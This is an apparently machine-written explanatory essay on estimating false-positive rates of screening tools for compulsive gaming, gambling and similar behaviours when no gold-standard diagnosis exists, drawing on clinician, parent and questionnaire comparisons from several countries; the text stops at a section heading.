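# Measuring False Positives in the Detection of Compulsive Behaviour Without a Gold Standard

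## What a false-positive rate requires, and why compulsion has no gold standard

A detector of compulsive behaviour is a procedure that flags people as having lost control of something they do, such as gambling, gaming, shopping, scrolling through social media, or talking to a chatbot. Many detectors are short questionnaires. Others are formulas that score a gambling operator's account records, or machine-learning models that classify conversations. Researchers use detectors to estimate how many people have a problem, clinics use them to choose whom to interview, and companies use them to choose which customers to contact. Every detector flags some people wrongly, and the usual measure of that error is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the detector flags.

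A man fills in a gambling questionnaire and admits to betting more than he meant to and feeling guilty about it. His score is above the cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a case, so he is flagged. He replies that he likes betting and could stop if he wanted to. If he is right, the flag is a false positive, but someone has to establish that he is right by some means other than the questionnaire before it can be counted as one. Whatever they check the flag against is the reference standard, and a reference standard accurate enough to treat as the truth is a gold standard. An X-ray comes close for a broken wrist. Christensen (2026) writes in *Radical changes could be coming to ‘psychiatry’s bible’* that a blood test can pinpoint the bacterium or virus behind an infection, whereas psychiatry has few simple tests of any kind.

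### The two-by-two table

Suppose for now that a gold standard exists. Sorting people by their true status and by the detector's verdict gives four groups.

| | Has the condition | Lacks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the detector does not flag, TN / (TN + FP). The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or FP / (FP + TN). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, TP / (TP + FP).

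The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom a detector flags. People often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which can be much higher when the condition is rare. Suppose a detector with sensitivity and specificity of 99%, better than any questionnaire in this field, screens 10,000 people at a base rate of 1% (the share of the population that has the condition). It flags 99 of the 100 people who have the condition and 99 of the 9,900 who do not, so half of its flags are wrong.

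*The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys* (Maraz, Király and Demetrovics, 2015) contains the standard warning about addiction surveys. It repeats a complaint that researchers had begun to turn everyday habits, such as tango dancing, into addictions, and adds a statistical reason for suspicion. The Compulsive Buying Scale has a reported sensitivity of 89.8% and specificity of 85.3%. If 4.9% of the population are compulsive buyers, which is the paper's estimate from pooled surveys, only 24% of the people who score positive would have the disorder. For a scale of internet addiction with a sensitivity of 80.5%, a specificity of 82.4% and a base rate of 2.1%, the paper puts the figure at 8.9%, so about 91 of every 100 people flagged would be false positives.

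The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who reads a headline about millions of addicts should do it. But it treats sensitivity and specificity as known, and both can be calculated only for people whose true status has already been established. Maraz and colleagues concede that, because the reference standard for the buying scale was a group of shoppers who called themselves compulsive, the 24% is strictly the chance that a flagged person is a self-identified compulsive buyer. They propose testing scales against clinical interviews, which would replace the shopper's judgment with the clinician's.

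Their internet example also applies a specificity measured in a clinic to a survey of the general population. A detector with a specificity of 82.4% flags 17.6% of the people who lack the condition, so it should flag at least 17.6% of any population. The population survey with the same scale reported internet addiction in only 2.1%. If that figure is the share of respondents above the cutoff, as survey prevalences usually are, the scale cannot have had the same specificity in the survey as in the clinic. The survey may have used a stricter cutoff, or ordinary people without the condition may score far lower than the treatment seekers on whom the scale's makers tested it. In either case, the 82.4% should not be used in the calculation, and the figure of 91 false positives in every 100 positives does not follow. The survey flagged only about 2% of people in total, so its false-positive rate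 can hardly have been above about 2%, but how many of those flags were wrong is unknown.

An imperfect reference standard can make the measured false-positive rate too high or too low. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are compulsive, and a perfect detector flags exactly those 100. If the reference standard is an interview, and 30 of the 100 convince the interviewer that nothing is wrong, the table will count 930 people as not having the condition. Because 30 of them are flagged, the detector gets a false-positive rate of 3.2% despite having made no mistakes. The rate can also be too low. If a questionnaire wrongly flags 50 enthusiastic players who are in full control of themselves, and the interviewer hears the same enthusiasm and wrongly diagnoses the same 50, the table will show no false positives.

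### The condition itself

The detectors are meant to find compulsion, which is action driven by a desire the person cannot adequately control. This differs from acting on a strong desire the person is content to follow. The philosophical version of this contrast comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), and it depends on the fact that people have desires about their own desires.

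A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be their will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so that he can understand them, but does not want it to move him to take the drug.

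Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He acts on it anyway, and he can truthfully describe what drives him as "a force other than his own" (quoted in Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper). The willing addict has the same craving and would act on it whatever he thought of it, but he is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt also describes a wanton addict, who never considers which of his desires he would prefer to act on.

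Most criteria for behavioural addiction include failed attempts to stop. Frankfurt's unwilling addict can report such attempts, but the willing addict has never tried to stop, and neither has a hobbyist who could stop tomorrow, so the willing addict and the hobbyist give the same answer. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both addicts lack control over what they do and differ in whether the act expresses the self. If compulsion means lack of control, a detector that doesn't flag the willing addict has missed a case, but if it means conflict with one's own wishes, the detector is correct. Researchers have to make a non-statistical decision about whether he counts as a case before they can count errors.

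Addiction scientists have not settled on one meaning of "compulsive" either. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig et al., 2021) notes that the prominent theories describe a shift from controlled to compulsive drug use but define "compulsive" differently. Some theories use it for a habit that no longer responds to its results. Others mean that cues associated with the drug have acquired too strong a pull, or that bad feelings drive the use. The word has its clearest use in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in a sense few keen gamers would apply to themselves: a person washes their hands until the skin breaks, consciously wishing to do otherwise, and grows more anxious when they resist.

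### Irresistible, or only not resisted

Even if everyone agreed that control was the thing to measure, an observer would still have to distinguish a gambler who could not stop from one who could have stopped but did not. Both place the bet. They differ in what would have happened if each had tried harder, or if the bet had cost more, and a record of what they did doesn't show that.

American courts faced this problem in the early 1980s. Federal defendants could plead insanity on the cognitive ground that they could not appreciate the wrongfulness of their act, or on the volitional ground that they could not conform their conduct to the law. The American Psychiatric Association (1983), in its *Statement on the Insanity Defense*, wanted to keep the defence in some form, and PsychiatryOnline recounts that it called for a tighter version at a news conference that January. The law professor Richard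 Bonnie, who helped to draft the statement, argued in an article the same year that there was no objective basis for distinguishing "between the impulse that was irresistible and the impulse not resisted". In *United States v. Lyons*, a man charged with obtaining narcotics by fraud blamed his addiction. The Fifth Circuit (1984), a federal appeals court, quoted Bonnie when it abolished the volitional ground in that case. The judges wrote that most psychiatrists no longer believed they had the scientific means to measure a person's capacity for self-control.

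Brain research may not have closed that gap in the more than forty years since then. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) reports that people with internet gaming disorder show patterns of brain activity similar to those in substance addictions. Morse (1994), in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness*, gives a reason for caution about such findings, which is that all behaviour has causes, whether or not it is compelled. Hunger causes a writer who has worked through dinner to eat late at night, but we don't conclude that she was unable to wait until morning. Similarly, a brain pattern may explain why someone plays without showing that the person could not have stopped. Morse adds that neither experts nor anyone else agree on what terms such as "compulsion" and "irresistible impulse" mean, so it is unclear what a scan would have to match.

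The more promising test is to change the incentives for the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, accept that addicts resist at times and respond to incentives and threats, and they note that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. This is strong evidence against seeing addiction as a kind of reflex, but weaker evidence against compulsion in a milder sense. Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?*, observe that psychological therapy would be pointless if patients had no voluntary influence over their symptoms, so responsiveness to incentives cannot by itself show that there is no disorder. Robinson and Berridge also allow for a motivational kind of compulsion, in which the urge is intense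 enough to prevail, often against a sincere wish to quit.

Under the incentive test, a gambler who would stop at gunpoint but not to pay his mortgage has some control. Whether that control is adequate depends on how large an incentive a person should need to stop, which the experiment cannot determine.

The alternative is to use the gambler's own account as the reference standard, but people can be sincere and still wrong about what they are choosing. Robinson and Berridge describe a laboratory study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. The dose was too small to produce any feeling or any measurable change in heart function. The users reported that both buttons delivered placebo, and often insisted that they had been sampling the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. The study used a drug at an unusual dose,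 so gamers and bettors may not be equally unaware of their own choices.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Most of the world uses two manuals to define mental disorders: the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR (the revised fifth edition of the DSM) and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 (the eleventh revision of the ICD). They differ on which behavioural addictions (addiction-like patterns that involve no drug) exist.

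*Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2024) describes gambling disorder as the only behavioural addiction that DSM-5 treats as an established diagnosis. According to Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?* (2026), the DSM of 1980 grouped pathological gambling with kleptomania and pyromania as a disorder of impulse control, and DSM-5 renamed it gambling disorder and moved it to the addictions in 2013. ICD-11's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* (2025) has entries for gambling disorder and gaming disorder, plus a residual code for other specified cases. ICD-11 also includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues, in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*, place it in the impulse control group, where the DSM used to put gambling.

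| Behaviour | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Gambling disorder, an addictive disorder | Gambling disorder, an addictive behaviour |
| Gaming | Internet gaming disorder, a condition for further research | Gaming disorder, an addictive behaviour |
| Sexual behaviour | No diagnosis | Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, an impulse control disorder |
| Social media use | No diagnosis | No entry of its own |
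| Chatbot use | No diagnosis | No entry of its own |

A clinician who believed a patient was addicted to a chatbot could at most use ICD-11's residual code, which has no criteria specific to chatbots.

Little of this changed in 2025 or 2026. In May 2026 the American Psychiatric Association still listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further research, alongside caffeine use disorder. The proposed change to the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* that it opened for public comment until April 2026 concerned the severity of autism. In January 2026 it announced plans to rebuild the manual, but KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reported no strict timeline. Mark Griffiths, a British researcher on behavioural addiction, told Live Science that gaming disorder would "definitely" gain full recognition in the next edition, and he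 expects it to be the only addition. The new manual is also to cover biological markers, but Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026) cites a vice chair of the planning committee as saying that promising ones may not yet be ready for use with patients, so a blood test for compulsion is not imminent.

Official recognition would not supply a gold standard. The WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) defines gaming disorder by impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continuation despite harm. The pattern must be severe enough to cause significant impairment in a person's life. Researchers dispute whether these are the right criteria for gaming. Even with fixed criteria, a clinician has to judge whether control is impaired, which the courts found no way to measure, and whether the impairment in the person's life is significant.

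### A hidden fact or no determinate fact

Those two judgements can fail for different reasons. Judging whether the thirty-year-old bettor can stop may be hard because the answer is hidden. He may be lying, he may never have tested himself, or the interviewer may be tired. In his dissent in *Lyons*, Rubin (1984) reasoned in roughly this way about self-control. He argued that even if psychiatrists had no useful evidence to give, a court would still have to ask about the defendant's actual state of mind, as juries do whenever they infer knowledge or intention. The majority was closer to his view than its ruling suggests. It compared the matter to angels, since one can accept that they exist without knowing how many can dance on the head of a pin.

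If there is a hidden fact about whether someone's behaviour is compulsive, then a detector has a definite false-positive rate, even if nobody knows it. Bank records, a spouse's account or a few months of observation could bring an estimate closer to that rate.

The other possibility is that control comes in degrees, with no natural point at which it becomes inadequate. Bonnie's sentence about impulses ends with a difference of degree, between "substantial impairment of capacity and some lesser impairment". Complete knowledge of the bettor, including what he would do at every price, would show how much control he has but would not settle whether that degree of control counts as compulsive.

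The false-positive rate for compulsion depends on where the line between compulsive and non-compulsive is drawn, even when measurement is perfect. Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 people by their degree of control without error and flags the 60 who have least. If a committee draws the line so that 20 people count as compulsive, 40 of the other 980 are flagged and the false-positive rate is 4.1%. If the committee draws it at 60, with the same people and detector, the rate is zero. At 100 the rate is still zero, but the detector misses 40 cases.

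Some cases are clear even without a gold standard. Someone who bets on one horse race a year is not a compulsive gambler by any sensible definition, so flagging them is a false positive. Someone who keeps stealing to gamble, and keeps begging for help to stop, very probably is a compulsive gambler. One could therefore report a false-positive rate among the clear non-cases only, but this would leave out the ambiguous cases, which include most of the people anyone would want a detector to assess.

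Compulsion probably involves both problems at once, and they are hard to distinguish using the data. Suppose two competent clinicians interview the bettor and only one diagnoses him. Either problem could produce this same record. If there is a hidden fact about whether he is compulsive, one clinician is wrong, and a third interview gives more evidence about which. If he is a borderline case, both may have understood him perfectly and disagree only about how much control is enough, so a third interview adds another opinion on that question.

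## Clinicians, parents and adolescents as the standard for gaming disorder

In several studies of gaming disorder, two judges have assessed the same player. These studies compare pupils' questionnaires with clinicians' diagnoses, clinicians with other clinicians, and children with their parents. Most use the DSM-5 proposal for internet gaming disorder, which lists nine signs: preoccupation with games, distress when unable to play, a need to play more and more, failed attempts to cut down, loss of other interests, continuing to play despite known problems, lying about the amount played, playing to escape a bad mood, and risking friendships, school or work. A player with five or more counts as a case. Researchers dispute the list, but in most of these comparisons both judges apply the same one.

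### A questionnaire judged by clinicians

The largest comparison comes from iCURE, a study of 2,319 Korean pupils in the third, fourth and seventh grades, mostly at schools in Seoul. *Discordance between self-report and clinical diagnosis of Internet gaming disorder in adolescents* (Jeong, Yim and colleagues, 2018) compares the pupils' own answers with a clinician's diagnosis.

Every pupil filled in two questionnaires. The IGDQ, the detector under test, has one yes-or-no question for each of the nine signs and counts five yeses as a case. The other, the IGUESS, helped determine whom the clinicians would interview. They interviewed pupils who scored at least 6 on it, a low threshold equivalent to about two mild symptoms. They also interviewed pupils who had chosen the same number for every item, even those with reversed wording, and pupils who reported suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts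 in the past year. These rules selected 834 pupils, and the clinicians judged that 43 of them had the disorder.

The researchers also drew a random sample of 232 pupils, a tenth of the cohort, and had clinicians interview all of them regardless of their scores. Four received the diagnosis, including two who had met none of the selection rules. Those two brought the total to 45 cases. The other 228 pupils in the random sample served as the non-cases.

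Five psychiatrists and four clinical psychologists interviewed the pupils face to face at school, without knowing the questionnaire results. They had trained together for four days, and they discussed doubtful cases at the end of each day of interviews. For a diagnosis, they required five of the nine signs and some impairment in the pupil's life.

| | Clinician diagnoses the disorder | Clinician does not |
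|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire positive | 25 | 22 |
| Questionnaire negative | 20 | 206 |

The questionnaire flagged 25 of the 45 cases, a sensitivity of 55.6%, and 22 of the 228 non-cases, a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Just over half of the flags in the table are therefore correct, but this proportion cannot be applied to all 2,319 pupils, because the table includes every case the clinicians found among them and only about a tenth of the pupils without the disorder.

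The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds the missing non-cases back. At the cohort's prevalence of 1.94%, 45 pupils have the disorder and 2,274 do not. The questionnaire flags 25 of the 45 and 9.6% of the 2,274, which is about 219. So roughly 25 of 244 flags, or one in ten, would be clinical cases. The random sample gives a rough check because its pupils were not selected for high scores. It contained all 22 false positives and only four cases, so even if the questionnaire had flagged all four, at most 4 of 26 flags would have been correct.

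The IGUESS probably did somewhat better. Jeong, Yim and colleagues (2021), in *Factors associated with severity, incidence or persistence of internet gaming disorder*, report that 175 pupils (7.5%) were at high risk at the start of the study, with scores of 10 or more. The selection rules led to only 43 diagnoses, so at most a quarter of the 175 can have been clinical cases, provided that clinicians saw nearly all of them. Jo and colleagues (2017), in *The Internet Game Use-Elicited Symptom Screen*, had tested the same cutoff on 121 adolescents from schools and health services, with a clinician's interview as the gold standard, and found a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 86.7%. That specificity cannot hold in the cohort, because it would mean flagging about 13% of the pupils without the disorder, and the IGUESS flagged only 7.5% of all pupils. The clinic figure for the internet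 addiction scale could not hold in a population survey for the same reason.

### How good the clinicians are as a standard

All of these figures assume that the clinician was right. Some of the false positives may not involve a mistake by anyone, because the questionnaire counted five signs as a case, whereas the clinicians also required impairment. A boy who truthfully reported five signs but was doing well at home and at school would count as a false positive, even if he and the clinician agreed on all the facts. Jeong and colleagues do not say how many of the 22 were like this. They concede that nobody has clearly established the diagnostic threshold through formal testing, which makes it harder to say whether the questionnaire or the interview was wrong.

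The clinicians probably also missed some cases, because most of the pupils they never saw had low scores on a self-report questionnaire, and self-report was the method being tested. In the random sample, 2 of the 153 pupils who met none of the selection rules had the disorder. Jeong and colleagues extrapolate from those two that the clinicians missed about 12 cases in the cohort. If the questionnaire flagged none of the 12, its sensitivity would fall from 55.6% to about 44% (25 of 57). The false-positive rate would not change, because a clinician had interviewed all 228 non-cases.

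It is unclear whether the clinicians heard from caregivers as well as pupils. The 2018 paper describes only one-to-one interviews with pupils. *Association Between Mental Health Problems and Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a later paper on the same cohort, identifies the interview as the DIA. According to Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Diagnostic Interview for Internet Addiction (DIA) in Clinical Practice*, an interviewer using the DIA questions both the adolescent and a caregiver. If the clinicians heard only the pupil, a boy who hid his symptoms on the questionnaire could hide them again in the interview, and he would appear in the table as a true negative.

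The IGDQ is the self-report version of a structured interview that was itself checked against clinicians' judgement. *The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 Internet Gaming Disorder* (Koo, Han and colleagues, 2017) compared the interview's results with clinicians' "diagnostic impression" of 236 adolescents. It reports likelihood ratios of 10.93 for a positive result and 0.35 for a negative one, which imply a sensitivity of about 67% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. Even with a trained person asking the questions, the interview missed about a third of the adolescents whom clinicians thought disordered.

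Each pupil in iCURE saw only one clinician, so the study cannot show how often a second would have disagreed. Jeong and colleagues report 91% agreement on the diagnosis, without correcting for chance. That correction matters a great deal for a rare condition. Two clinicians who each independently diagnosed 2% of pupils at random would agree about 96% of the time, because both would say no to nearly every pupil.

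The usual correction is Cohen's kappa. If p₀ is the agreement that two judges actually reach, and pₑ is the agreement they would reach by chance given how often each of them says yes, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, measured how consistently psychiatrists in China diagnosed gaming disorder. They chose 200 students aged 15 to 18 from a vocational boarding school, 120 of them from the group with the highest scores on a test of internet addiction. Two psychiatrists saw each student together. One led the interview, and the other watched and could ask further questions at the end. The seven psychiatrists worked in 21 different pairings and alternated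 between the two roles. After each interview, the two made their diagnoses independently.

By the DSM-5 criteria, both psychiatrists diagnosed 27 students and neither diagnosed 149, so they agreed on 88% of the students. They would have agreed on 68% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.62. With the ICD-11 guidelines, which also let them choose a milder category of hazardous gaming, kappa was 0.55. These values are conventionally called "substantial" and "moderate" agreement, respectively.

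Treating one psychiatrist as the reference standard for the other shows what such values mean in practice. The paper does not make this calculation, but its tables contain the numbers. By DSM-5, the interviewers diagnosed 31 students and the observers 47. If the interviewers were right, the observers wrongly flagged 20 of 169 students, a false-positive rate of 11.8%. If the observers were right, the interviewers wrongly flagged 4 of 153, or 2.6%. The gap is wider by ICD-11, with which the observers diagnosed 57 students and the interviewers 29, all of whom were among the 57. The observers' false-positive rate is then 16.4%, and the interviewers' is zero. Ma and colleagues do not explain why the observers diagnosed so many more students. One or two lenient psychiatrists are unlikely to be the reason, because all the psychiatrists switched between interviewing and observing.

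As Ma and colleagues point out, a joint interview tends to produce a higher kappa than two separate ones, because both clinicians receive nearly the same information. Since both psychiatrists heard the student's answers in the same interview, the 24 disagreements under DSM-5 probably come from how they weighed those answers. The choice of manual affected the diagnosis less than the choice of psychiatrist. When the same psychiatrist diagnosed the same student by both manuals, kappa was 0.85, although someone who fills in both forms after one interview may be trying to be consistent.

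Much of the disagreement between raters seems to arise at the diagnostic cutoff. In *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth*, Wichstrøm, Stenseng and colleagues (2018) used a clinical interview with ten-year-olds in Trondheim, and raters who knew nothing about the children recoded 88 of the interviews. The two codings had an intraclass correlation of 0.90 for the number of symptoms, where 1 would mean identical counts, but a kappa of only 0.65 for the diagnosis. If one rater counts four symptoms in a child and another counts five, they reach different diagnoses even though their counts are close. However, only 1.7% of the children had the disorder, so 88 interviews would normally include one or two cases, and this kappa may depend on very few children.

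The Korean questionnaire's false-positive rate of 9.6% against a clinician is therefore within the range of rates found when one Chinese psychiatrist was measured against another. The two samples are too different for a direct comparison, since Ma and colleagues sought out heavy internet users and Jeong and colleagues chose their non-cases at random. Still, some of the 22 false positives would quite possibly have been true positives with a different interviewer. Formulas can correct an error rate measured against an imperfect reference, but they need the reference's own error rates, or assumptions in their place.

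### The pupils in dispute

Another way to assess the clinician's diagnosis as a standard is to look at the 42 pupils whose questionnaire result differed from it. Jeong and colleagues expected the false positives to resemble healthy pupils and the false negatives to resemble cases. Their averages were as follows.

| | Neither (206) | Questionnaire only (22) | Clinician only (20) | Both (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
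| Gaming on weekdays, minutes a day | 65 | 133 | 96 | 215 |
| Anxiety | 29.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 39.8 |
| Aggression | 56.8 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| Trouble with self-control | 16.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| Self-esteem | 31.0 | 28.9 | 26.3 | 24.8 |
| Family support | 34.4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.7 |
| Suicidal experience in the past year | 13.6% | 18.2% | 35.0% | 32.0% |

Jeong and colleagues read this as support for the clinicians' diagnoses. The pupils whom only the questionnaire flagged did not differ significantly from healthy pupils in anxiety, aggression, self-esteem, family support or suicidality, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have been boasting. The pupils whom only the clinician diagnosed were much more like those whom both identified. Four of these 20 had marked the same number throughout the IGUESS, and another four reported no symptoms, though they seemed to have read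 everything carefully. Korean pupils also have a reason to keep their scores low, because the government surveys several grades each year and steers high-risk pupils towards an intervention.

This is reasonable evidence that the questionnaire missed troubled children, but weaker evidence that the 22 were healthy. In a group that small, a real difference from healthy pupils could fail to reach significance, and on aggression the 22 did not differ significantly from the agreed cases either. They clearly differed from healthy pupils only in self-control, where they scored about as badly as the agreed cases. This weakens the case that they were healthy, because gaming disorder is a disorder of impaired control.

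The suicidality figures are also hard to interpret. Reporting a suicidal experience was one way pupils qualified for a clinical interview, so the researchers were more likely to find cases among suicidal pupils, whereas the non-cases came from a random sample. Some of the difference in suicidality between the groups may therefore come from how pupils were selected.

On all five psychological scales, the four groups fall in the same order, with the two disputed groups between the clear cases and the clear non-cases. One would expect this if gaming problems were a matter of degree and the questionnaire and the clinician had slightly different thresholds. The same order could also arise if the disorder were all-or-nothing and each disputed group contained both real cases and healthy children, since the group's average would then fall in the middle.

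Jeong and colleagues proposed to find out by following the pupils over time. The data should exist, since *Preschool Exposure to Online Games and Internet Gaming Disorder in Adolescents* gives follow-up rates for the cohort of 95% after one year and 92% after two. But the main results the researchers have published since concern who develops or keeps the disorder, not what happened to the 42. Jeong and colleagues' 2021 paper links persistently high questionnaire scores to symptoms of ADHD and to four or more hours of online play a day. The 2025 paper associates a mental health problem at the start with about twice the odds of a later gaming disorder diagnosis.

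The 2025 paper provides a baseline for interpreting such a follow-up. Over the two later visits, clinicians diagnosed 115 pupils, or 5.0% of the cohort, at least once. If the 22 false positives were as likely to be diagnosed as the cohort overall, about one of them should have received a diagnosis by then. If six or seven had, the questionnaire would look better than the table suggests, though it would remain unclear whether those pupils already had the disorder at the first interview or developed it later.

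### Parents against children

Kewitz, Vonderlin and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated Prevalence of Unreported IGD Cases*, note that clinicians normally weigh a patient's account against someone else's, usually a parent's if the patient is a child. Wichstrøm and colleagues decided not to ask parents because they expected parents to report too little. They reasoned that children who play too much often deceive their parents about it, and that parents have limited access to inner states such as craving and a sense of lost control.

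In a Japanese sample, parents reported more signs of gaming disorder than their children did. Tateno, Shimode and colleagues (2026), in *Parent–child discrepancies in screening for Internet Gaming Disorder*, gave matching questionnaires to 58 patients at two child psychiatry clinics and to a parent of each. The patients were aged 10 to 18 and played games for at least an hour a week. Parent and child separately answered nine yes-or-no items, with a cutoff of five. The parents' scores averaged 3.8 and the children's 2.7. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.61, but parents and children agreed only slightly better than chance on who reached the cutoff (kappa = 0.16).

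| | Parent's score 5 or more | Parent's score below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Child's score 5 or more | 4 | 1 |
| Child's score below 5 | 20 | 33 |

No clinician's diagnosis of gaming disorder enters this table, so either column of answers could serve as the reference standard. Suppose the children are right about themselves. Then 53 of them do not have the disorder, their parents flagged 20 of those 53, and the parents' false-positive rate is 38%. Now suppose the parents are right. Then 34 children do not have the disorder, one of them flagged himself or herself, and the children's false-positive rate is 3%. (These calculations are not in the paper either.)

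The reversal comes from how the rate is calculated. Both versions include the 33 children whom nobody flagged and differ only in whose extra flags count as errors. Whichever judge flags more people therefore always gets the higher false-positive rate, even if that judge is closer to the truth. Swapping the judges changes the other measures too. About one in ten of the Korean questionnaire's flags was right with clinicians as the reference, so clinicians would detect only about one case in ten if the questionnaire were the reference.

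The low kappa is almost entirely due to parents flagging many more children than flagged themselves. Parents flagged 24 children, including four of the five who flagged themselves. With totals this unequal, kappa could not have been higher than 0.24 even if parents had flagged all five.

Parents and children also seemed to agree roughly on the amount of play. Parents reported 3.8 hours on weekdays and 5.6 at weekends, while children reported 4.0 and 5.3. Tateno and colleagues suggest that parents and children apply different thresholds for when gaming becomes a problem. Similar averages do not prove that each parent agreed with their own child, and parents can observe hours more easily than a failed attempt to stop, so they may also have disagreed about the facts. But different thresholds would explain why the scores rise together and why nearly all the disagreements at the cutoff go in one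 direction.

Either the parent's report or the adolescent's could be the more trustworthy. Parents see the missed homework and family rows, which a child who is enjoying the game may not count as harm. But Tateno and colleagues report that heavy media coverage of the ICD-11 diagnosis has led many Japanese parents to regard long hours of play as a possible mental health problem. A parent who has read that coverage may answer yes to more items without having observed any change in the child.

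Kewitz and colleagues found a similar gap at a psychotherapy centre in Heidelberg. Among patients aged 11 to 17, 4.0% met the criteria by their own report (7 of 177) and 14.0% by their parents' report, and only four patients met them by both. The researchers conducted no diagnostic interviews, and nobody had validated the parents' version of the questionnaire. They think that the truth probably lies between the two figures, because parents tend to overestimate symptoms and adolescents to underestimate them. (Adults who call themselves addicted may err in the other direction.)

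Kewitz and colleagues argue that the adolescents under-report, citing earlier work in which young patients reported more symptoms after four weeks of treatment while their parents reported fewer. They attribute the patients' increase to growing insight into their illness. That may be right, but treatment could also have taught the patients to describe their gaming as therapists do. Either way, their answers would move closer to their parents', so the narrowing gap does not show whose reports were accurate at the start.

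The true German prevalence need not lie between 4% and 14%, because the estimate depends on how researchers combine the parent's and child's reports. If a case requires both to report five signs, the estimate falls below 4%, and if either report is enough, it rises above 14%. In the Japanese clinics, the same choice changes the proportion of cases from 7% (4 of 58) to 43% (25 of 58). Both rules have a rationale, and researchers do not apply one consistently. Wichstrøm and colleagues, for example, interviewed both parent and child about anxiety, ADHD and other disorders and counted a symptom as present if either reported it, but they asked only the child about gaming.

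Other studies rely only on parents' ratings. *Association Between Dysfunctional Parenting Practices and Suspected Gaming Disorder* (2026), for example, used them to identify suspected cases among Japanese junior high school boys. If those families resembled the ones at the two clinics, asking the sons instead would have produced about a fifth as many suspected cases.

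## Competing definitions of gaming disorder and the choice of a cutoff

Clinicians, parents and adolescents can disagree about a player even when they use the same list of signs, and researchers also use different lists. Karhulahti, Vahlo and colleagues (2022), in *Ontological diversity in gaming disorder measurement*, gave one large sample four questionnaires, each based on a different definition of a gaming problem, and compared the groups each one flagged.

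### Four questionnaires and one population

The study is a registered report, so reviewers accepted its hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collected any data. A survey company recruited 8,217 people in Finland to represent the population by gender, region and age. People who had not played a video game in the past six months skipped the questionnaires and were counted as having no problem. The rest answered all four questionnaires in random order.

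| Questionnaire | Definition behind it | Rule for a case | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming Disorder Test | ICD-11 gaming disorder | Every criterion | 0.4% |
| IGDT-10 | DSM-5 internet gaming disorder | Five of nine signs | 0.9% |
| GAS-7 | DSM-IV pathological gambling, adapted to games | Four of seven signs | 6.9% |
| THL1 | The player's own judgement | Problems at least "sometimes" | 12.6% |

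Even without the self-assessment, the highest estimate is more than 17 times the lowest. The ICD-11 group contained only 31 people. Pennington (2022), who handled the peer review, asked in *Different ontologies, different constructs?* whether such small groups should be compared with the thousands of other respondents.

The groups also contained different people. Only 42% of the ICD-11 group met the DSM-5 criteria, which is 13 of the 31. The DSM-5 group fitted much better inside the DSM-IV group, with an overlap of 92%, or about 68 of 74 people. (The head counts follow from the published percentages.)

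If the ICD-11 questionnaire is the reference standard, about 61 of the 74 people whom the DSM-5 questionnaire flagged are false positives. Using the DSM-5 questionnaire as the standard instead would make 18 of the 31 people in the ICD-11 group false positives, and would mean that the ICD-11 questionnaire missed about 61 cases. The GAS-7 flagged about 567 people, at least 536 of whom are false positives by the ICD-11 standard, even if it caught all 31 cases. The paper doesn't include these calculations, which hold even if every participant accurately reported how they play.

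Karhulahti and colleagues had expected everyone in the ICD-11 group to meet the DSM-5 criteria too, because two clinical studies had found that pattern. In one, 36 of 100 people seeking treatment met both definitions, 25 met only the DSM-5 one, and nobody met only the ICD-11 one. In the other, 44 of 69 people with a DSM-5 diagnosis also met the ICD-11 criteria. The survey results may have differed because a population survey includes many more people near the cutoffs. People who seek treatment tend to have severe problems, and someone with nearly every sign will meet any definition.

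It also includes people who answer carelessly or as a joke. The survey contained two control questions, one of which told respondents to select "often", and the company removed anyone who failed both. Among those who remained, the share who failed that question rose with the gaming problems people reported, from 0.1% of those who gave the lowest answer on the THL1 to 22.7% of those who gave the highest. Leaving out everyone who failed it did not change the result of any hypothesis test. But some jokers will have passed, and a few of them could make up a noticeable share of a group of 31. Whether a flagged enthusiast is a false positive depends on which manual the researcher uses, but a flagged joker is a false positive under all four definitions.

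### What the definitions disagree about

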